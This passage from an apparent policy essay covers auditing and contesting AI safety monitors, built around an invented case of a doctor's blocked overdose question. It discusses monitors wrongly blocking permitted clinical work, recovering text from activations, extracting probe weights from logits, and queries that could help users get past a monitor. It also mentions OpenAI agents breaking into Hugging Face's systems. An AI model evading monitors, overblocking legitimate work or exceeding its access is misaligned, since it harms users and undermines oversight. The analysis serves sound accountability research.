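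Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a related method on GPT-2, a small, old model, and recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token texts exactly. Their method took about 27 seconds per token, while that of Nikolaou and colleagues took less than one second. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, worked with newer models and longer texts. From a middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, they recovered most of a 4,112-token medical consultation, with a token-matching score of 87 out of 100. Without the weights, they trained a second model to translate activations back into words and scored about 82 on texts of around 1,000 tokens.

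Dong and colleagues name a dishonest safety auditor as one possible attacker. They also found that adding noise to activations stops the attack only when there is enough noise to make the model much less useful. Adding noise to an archived copy would not affect the running model, which never reads that copy. But noise that hides the doctor's words would also make the comparison that justifies keeping the archive less accurate. Fingerprints and single scores contain far fewer numbers and should reveal less, though a high harm score next to a doctor's name is sensitive by itself.

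A company can limit who reads the record. Anthropic keeps prompts for a time partly because some attacks, such as hundreds of slight variations on one prompt, become visible only across many requests. Its staff can't read these prompts by default, and only a small group of approved reviewers can, for example after an automated system flags a conversation.

A company can also delete parts of the record at different times. If the chain contains a hash of the doctor's question instead of the question itself, the company can delete the text and leave the chain intact, though nobody can replay the decision afterward. The company should mix a random number into the hash and delete that number along with the text, because otherwise someone could guess likely questions and check which one matches the hash.

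If Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation on an organisation's or consumer's account, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Someone who asks about a decision in the third year may therefore find the score but not the text it was based on. The EU requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, so the time to investigate a decision could be even shorter.

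An operator could delete the text of undisputed decisions early and preserve the whole record, including the model and monitor versions, as soon as someone complains. That would protect most users' privacy and still allow disputed decisions to be replayed. But it works only if the doctor learns of the handoff and complains before the deletion date. The operator would also be unable to search the deleted text for harmful requests that the monitor missed.

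## How an auditor or a user could contest a decision

Suppose the doctor complains before the deletion date and the company preserves the whole record of the overdose question. The doctor could be making any of three complaints. The first is that the record is wrong, for instance because the probe never computed 0.70 or the company scored someone else's text. The second is that the monitor got this case wrong, since there was a real patient on the ward. The third is that the monitor is unfit for this kind of case, because it sends hospital toxicology questions to a weaker model far too often.

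Each complaint needs different evidence. Checking a complaint about the record requires running the system again with the company's cooperation, and the doctor can add only a copy of the question, the answer and the notice. For a complaint about the case, the doctor has nearly all the evidence that matters: the patient's notes, a hospital identity, and colleagues who were there. A complaint about fitness requires hundreds of similar questions, which the company has in its logs and a group of hospitals could also write.

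The remedy also depends on which challenge succeeds. If the record was wrong, the company has to correct it and decide again. If only the decision was wrong, the company has to reverse it. If the monitor is unfit, the company has to move a threshold, retrain the probe or treat hospitals separately, which also helps doctors who never complained.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should lead a decision maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. One kind is evidence that the input data was wrong, which supports a complaint about the record. Another is evidence the system never considered, such as the dated drafts of a student accused of cheating. The doctor's patient notes are also evidence of this second kind.

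They add disagreement among equally good models. Google's researchers trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, so rival probes are easy to come by. Suppose that 62 of 100 equally accurate probes would defer the doctor's question and 38 would pass it (invented figures). If deferring is correct given the text, 38 probes are wrong, and if passing is correct, 62 are. A probe picked at random is therefore wrong about this question with probability

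P(wrong) ≥ min(0.62, 0.38) = 0.38

and nobody has to settle which answer is correct to know that. The operator could reply that it kept the best probe and did not pick at random. That is a fair reply if the best probe was clearly better, and a poor one if it won by a hair.

### How much an auditor needs to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as scores, and white-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to modify the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

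Black-box access is especially inadequate for auditing monitors because it does not let an auditor study a filter separately from the system around it, as Casper and colleagues point out. An auditor who sees a refusal may not know whether it came from the probe, the reviewer or the main model. A developer who knows the test questions can also fix the system's behaviour on those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

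*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because outputs show how the system behaves and one standard procedure works on every company's product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts the same minimum, with generous query limits, but expects stronger assurance to require access to weights, activations and decision logs, which carries some risk of leaks or theft. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without defining the term. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and Casper, 2026) therefore proposes three named levels of access that companies and regulators could refer to.

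In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what they could see, their number of queries and their size. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger auditors, while seeing inside the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

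In another task, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the classifier's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.50), however many queries they made. Seeing the logit raised the AUROC by an average of 0.08, the last hidden layer added 0.06, and the first hidden layer added 0.05.

Both tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, so the sizes of these effects won't carry over to a large language model. But an auditor of a large model would probably still need little more than many queries to count a group's false alarms, and would need access to the model's internals to catch a company that falsifies a replay. Another test covered lies told by four large language models. With full access and the most data, the auditors' probes reached an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but 0.67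 on other kinds, so an auditor's own detector can also be unsuited to the case under review.

In practice, investigators may get much less access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything that was not public. Someone investigating a complaint about one misdirected question is unlikely to get more access than that.

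A company could instead run an auditor's tests on its own servers without sharing the weights. It would still have to be careful about what it returns, because exact logits paired with their activations can reveal a linear probe's weights. Each pair gives one linear equation in the weights and the constant. Four independent pairs are enough to solve for the hospital probe, which has three weights and one constant, and 188,417 are enough for a probe with 188,416 weights and a constant. Returning rounded scores without activations is much safer, and an auditor needs only those scores for most of the steps below.

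### The audit, step by step

| Step | Access needed | What a result against the company proves | What it would not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the decision | Weights and activations | The record misstates the score | That a correctly recorded score was right |
| Change one feature at a time | Scores; answers reveal only changes that cross a threshold | The score depends on something it should ignore | That this decision was wrong |
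| Swap the rule | Answers, with control of the reviewer's instructions | The reviewer does not apply the rule it cites | That its verdict was wrong |
| Compare with word counts and a random direction | Scores and training data for word counts; activations for a random direction | Training taught the probe little of use here | That this decision was wrong |
| Measure false alarms in the complainant's group | Answers only, if handoffs are visible | The monitor is unfit for the group at this threshold | Why, or that this doctor's case was an error |
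| Seek an independent judgement | The question and the facts, but nothing from inside the system | The decision was wrong in this case | How often such errors happen |

The auditor does the replay first because the tests on the probe use the same rebuilt system. If that system doesn't reproduce the original score, the test results apply to some other system. In the hospital case, the auditor runs the 392 recorded tokens through build 7 of the model and probe 12 and gets the recorded score of 0.70, within rounding error. The complaint about the record therefore fails.

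The auditor should also ask the doctor whether the recorded question is the one the doctor typed. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because of an error in its data on her debts. Showing her the data would reveal the error faster than any analysis of the bank's model. A replay can't reveal it, because it would repeat the calculation on the same wrong data.

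Next, the auditor edits the question and scores each version (invented figures):

| Version of the question | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| As the doctor sent it | 0.70 | Goes to the reviewer |
| "Usual" instead of "lethal" | 0.12 | Main model answers |
| With "My patient has taken an overdose" added | 0.25 | Main model answers |
| With an irrelevant sentence of the same length added | 0.69 | Goes to the reviewer |
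| With mistakes typical of a French speaker | 0.81 | Goes to the reviewer |

The doctor has little reason to object that the score depends on the mention of a patient, because it should. The last row is more troubling, because a monitor for harmful intent should not react to a writer's native language. An auditor who saw only the outcomes would miss this, since 0.70 and 0.81 both lead to the reviewer. Huang and Grote would let a person demand a review if changing a feature that the rules forbid the system to use would have changed the outcome. The doctor doesn't meet that condition, but a French-speaking colleague whose question scored 0.33, and would have scored 0.25 in fluent English, does, because the lower score would have led to a different outcome.

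Freiesleben and colleagues prove a limit on such tests. If two questions are similar enough to deserve the same treatment, but the monitor passes one and defers the other, one of those decisions must be wrong. Editing the doctor's question can reveal such an error, but it doesn't show whether the monitor was wrong about the doctor's question or the edited one.

Changing one feature at a time can also miss decisions that depend on a combination of features. Huang and Grote describe an applicant who would still have been rejected as a white woman or as a non-white man, but not as a white man. With five suspect features there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations to try, and with ten there are 1,023. An auditor could test all of them on a probe in either case, but a person with only a handful of attempts could not.

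The rule test works only on the reviewer, because the probe never receives a rule. The auditor hides the score from the reviewer, replaces "refuse questions about lethal quantities outside a clinical setting" with a rule that permits them, and checks whether the verdict changes. If it stays "harmful", the reviewer is ignoring the rule, as many fast detectors do, and its written reason did not decide the case. If the verdict changes on, say, 18 of 20 such questions, the reason the reviewer gave the doctor deserves some trust, though the reviewer still lacked the one fact that mattered.

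The auditor trains a simple word-count classifier on the probe's labelled examples and tests both on new clinical questions. If both rank the questions equally well, as they did in Sinha's test of attacked agents, the operator needs another reason to use the opaque probe. The probe's decisions could still be right, since a word like "lethal" is a useful signal.

To check whether the probe's training contributed anything, an auditor can replace its weights w with random numbers, which gives it a random direction, and measure the AUROC again. The result may well exceed 0.5 by chance when someone tries many layers and keeps the best one, so the random weights must get as many tries as the trained ones. When Sadhu and colleagues ran this check in their test on unfamiliar material, random directions averaged an AUROC of 0.557, well below the probe's average. On one set of legal questions, however,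 random directions scored 0.555, slightly above the probe, so its training on other material did not help there.

The auditor then asks other clinicians, from several hospitals, to write 300 harmless toxicology questions. The system defers 45 of them (15%) to the weaker model. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 11% and 20%. The system defers 2% of ordinary traffic, which would be about six questions out of 300. That 2% includes correct deferrals, so the gap between clinicians and other harmless users is, if anything, slightly larger than these figures suggest.

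The company could object that questions about poisons trigger the monitor no matter who asks them. The auditor can check this by also testing harmless toxicology questions from the public. If the system defers 15% of those too, the cause is the subject rather than the asker's profession, but the monitor is still a bad fit for a hospital.

A separate threshold for hospital accounts may be the remedy. Sadhu and colleagues found that their probe's direction transferred to new domains much better than its threshold did. With one fixed threshold for every domain, false alarms rose to between 77% and 94% at a setting meant to catch 95% of violations. If the operator had raised the lower limit to 0.75 for hospital accounts, the main model would have answered the doctor. The auditor would then have to repeat the planted misuse attempts, because the higher limit would also make it easier for a poisoner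 who works in a hospital to get an answer.

Finally, two toxicologists judge the case without seeing the score or the verdict. They should judge it first from the question alone and then with the ward notes. If they too would have wanted more information before answering the question without the notes, the monitor made an understandable mistake. With the notes, they find the question harmless, so the complaint about the case succeeds. The company's moderator had in effect already accepted this by restoring the main model.

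The complaint about fitness also succeeds, and it is the only one that changes anything for the next doctor. If a company treated every complaint as a dispute about the record, it would rerun the probe, get 0.70 and close the case.

### The routes users have now

No user can demand such an audit from Anthropic or OpenAI today. On Claude's Fable models, a user whose question goes to a weaker model can edit the message and try again, or report the block through "Send feedback". The user can also turn off automatic switching, so that a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. Anthropic warns that returning to Fable may trigger the same safeguard if the original question is still in the conversation. The appeal form described in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* is for people who have lost their accounts, and there is no equivalent for a single blocked question. Anthropic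 still charges for a biology question blocked before any answer appears, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks.

OpenAI has a thumbs-down button, but pressing it does not immediately lift extra checks on an account. Users whose harmless requests are repeatedly blocked can write to support with the request's identifier, the exact message and the time. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that developers can lose access to the model for up to seven days if suspicious traffic passes a threshold, unless support restores it sooner. If an organisation does not give each of its users a separate identifier, everyone in it can lose access because of one person.

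Anthropic and OpenAI let some professionals prove who they are. Security researchers can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, and each company has a similar scheme for the life sciences. A hospital's credentials, for example, can help confirm that someone who types "my patient has taken an overdose" is a clinician, which the text alone can't show. But users have to be verified in advance, so these schemes don't help a doctor who discovers the problem when they urgently need an answer.

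Editing a blocked prompt and retrying is quicker than contesting the decision, but it leaves the decision unchallenged. Huang and Grote call this recourse, which means changing something to get a better decision next time while accepting that the last one was correct. If a doctor rewords a wrongly blocked question, the doctor gets an answer, but the company never learns that its monitor was wrong. From the outside, the rewording also looks much like an attacker's attempt to get past the monitor.

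One remedy for an unfit monitor is to retrain it, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its biology classifier in August 2026. The company first rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and generated new training data. Anthropic describes the result as a change to the boundary between what the classifier allows and what it blocks, and it did not revisit individual decisions.

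Nothing Anthropic has published shows that complaints caused the change. The only feedback it credits in its announcement came from experts. Elsewhere, Anthropic says that reports of wrongly blocked requests help it narrow its safeguards. That may well be true, but users cannot check it.

### How often appeals succeed

Companies publish more about appeals against bans than about appeals against blocked requests. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for the first half of 2026, and its *Platform Security* (2025) gives them for late 2024. For the second half of 2025, the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the number of bans, and No AI Lockout, a campaign that reproduces Anthropic's data, gives the appeal figures.

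| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold within a year, and the success rate of appeals tripled. The company may have banned more people wrongly or reviewed appeals more carefully, but these figures can't show which.

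Appeal figures don't show what share of bans were wrongful. Anthropic admitted 42,000 mistakes in the first half of 2026, or 0.4% of bans. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. But people who know they broke the rules may not bother to appeal, and people who did nothing wrong may open an account elsewhere instead.

Appeals against social media platforms succeed more often. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that this was about 30% of the 165 million decisions users contested.

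Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned 59% of the 2,907 decisions in which it could review the content from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). That figure includes complaints about harmful posts that platforms had left up. The centre overturned 52% of decisions to remove a user's own content, which are closer to the doctor's case. It overturned 35% of account suspensions, out of fewer than 150 cases.

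People who take a dispute to an outside body are probably more persistent and surer of their case than those who click a company's appeal button, so we can't safely conclude that outsiders judge more fairly than companies do.

The centre's other decisions are more useful to an auditor, because they show that winning an appeal does little for a user if the reviewer can't see the evidence and the platform doesn't have to act on the result. In 7,378 cases, 72% of the total, the platform never supplied the content, so the centre decided for the user by default without reviewing it. The centre's decisions don't bind the platforms, and it lacks consistent data on whether they comply. Over 5,000 people had eligible disputes about suspended accounts, and nearly all of them got at best a default decision.

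These rates don't apply to a single blocked request. A suspended account or deleted post can still be restored months later, but the doctor needed an answer within minutes, and the centre took 65 days on average. A ban is also serious enough to be worth appealing, while most people whose question is blocked will rephrase it or ask elsewhere. And the law that produces these figures may not cover the block. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025*, published under that law, covers ChatGPT Search, and *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported in April that the Commission was still assessing how strictly to regulate that service. The figures are still a warning that reviewers find a substantial number of mistakes when people ask for a second look at decisions made in bulk.

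### The argument for a right to contest

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that a person affected by an AI decision should have a legal right to challenge it. US proposals had mostly relied on controlling whole systems in advance, for instance through risk assessments. Kaminski and Urban want to add an individual right based on due process, the principle that whoever has power over people must give them a fair hearing. The doctor's case illustrates why both are needed, since no advance test of the system could have established that this patient existed.

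A legal right to contest a decision can follow four models, depending on whether the law sets precise rules or general standards, and whether it covers only procedure or also what a person is entitled to. For monitors, "answer every complaint within an hour" would be a precise rule about procedure, and "handle complaints promptly and fairly" would be a general standard. "A verified clinician must receive the main model's answer" would create an entitlement, and it is the only one of the three under which a clinician would know in advance whether a complaint should succeed.

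One objection to a right to appeal is that few people would use it. Anthropic receives only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 accounts it bans, and a block harms the user much less than a ban. People who appeal are also likely to have more time, confidence and fluency than those who don't, so a company that corrected its monitor only in response to appeals would mainly fix the errors that affect them. This is a good reason to measure false alarms in groups that don't appeal, but a weaker reason to deny a hearing to someone who does. Hearings would also take little work, since at 3.5 appeals per 100 flags, the 500 final flags per million exchanges implied by Anthropic's trial would lead to about 18 appeals.

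Another objection is that the hearing could make decisions worse. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* warns that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. A rival proposal would therefore give people a right to a well-calibrated machine rather than a human reviewer. The warning applies most strongly when a reviewer second-guesses the machine using the same data. An appeal is different if it introduces evidence the machine did not have, such as the ward notes. The company could exclude most second-guessing by limiting appeals to cases with new evidence or a demonstrated fault.

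Reviewers may also have a reason to uphold decisions triggered by the monitor. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, a study of American copyright complaints, found that most online services removed material even when they doubted the complaint, because leaving it up could make them liable and removing it rarely did. Four removed everything they were asked to. An AI company has a similar incentive if it expects more blame for one poisoning than for leaving a thousand doctors' questions unanswered.

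*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a duty to respond to substantial points and a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any changes to the rules that followed. A register would expose a company that rejected every appeal, though it would not remove the incentive to reject them. It would also have shown whether complaints led Anthropic to change its biology boundary.

### What a counterfactual explanation adds

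To contest a decision, a person has to know what to argue. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed giving people counterfactual explanations that they could use to contest decisions. These explanations state what would have had to be different for the outcome to change, such as "the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". A company can find them by editing the text and scoring it again, as with the benefit applicant's missing rent, and almost anyone can understand them.

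But many such statements are true at once. The main model would have answered if the doctor had asked for the usual dose, mentioned the patient, or asked about a different drug. Huang and Grote point out that a company in a dispute can choose the statement least useful to its opponent. The doctor needs the lethal dose, so it doesn't help to learn that the model would have given the usual one. Statements that help users get an answer next time are also seldom good evidence of a mistake, because they concern things users can change, while evidence of unfair treatment often concerns things they can't, such as their native language.

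*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes software that checks each rejection with two queries, which test whether features linked to a protected group lowered the score. The software can send suspicious cases to a person before the rejection becomes final. A job application has separate fields that software can alter, but removing every trace of a doctor's native language from a question without changing its meaning would be much harder.

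Huang and Grote would let the affected person choose the changes and try several, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the field. They accept that the number of tries must be limited because each result reveals something about the model. If the monitor guards against poisoners, the results could also help dishonest users get past it. A hospital's case worker could therefore run the queries under a duty of confidence and tell the doctor only whether the monitor had relied on something it should have ignored.
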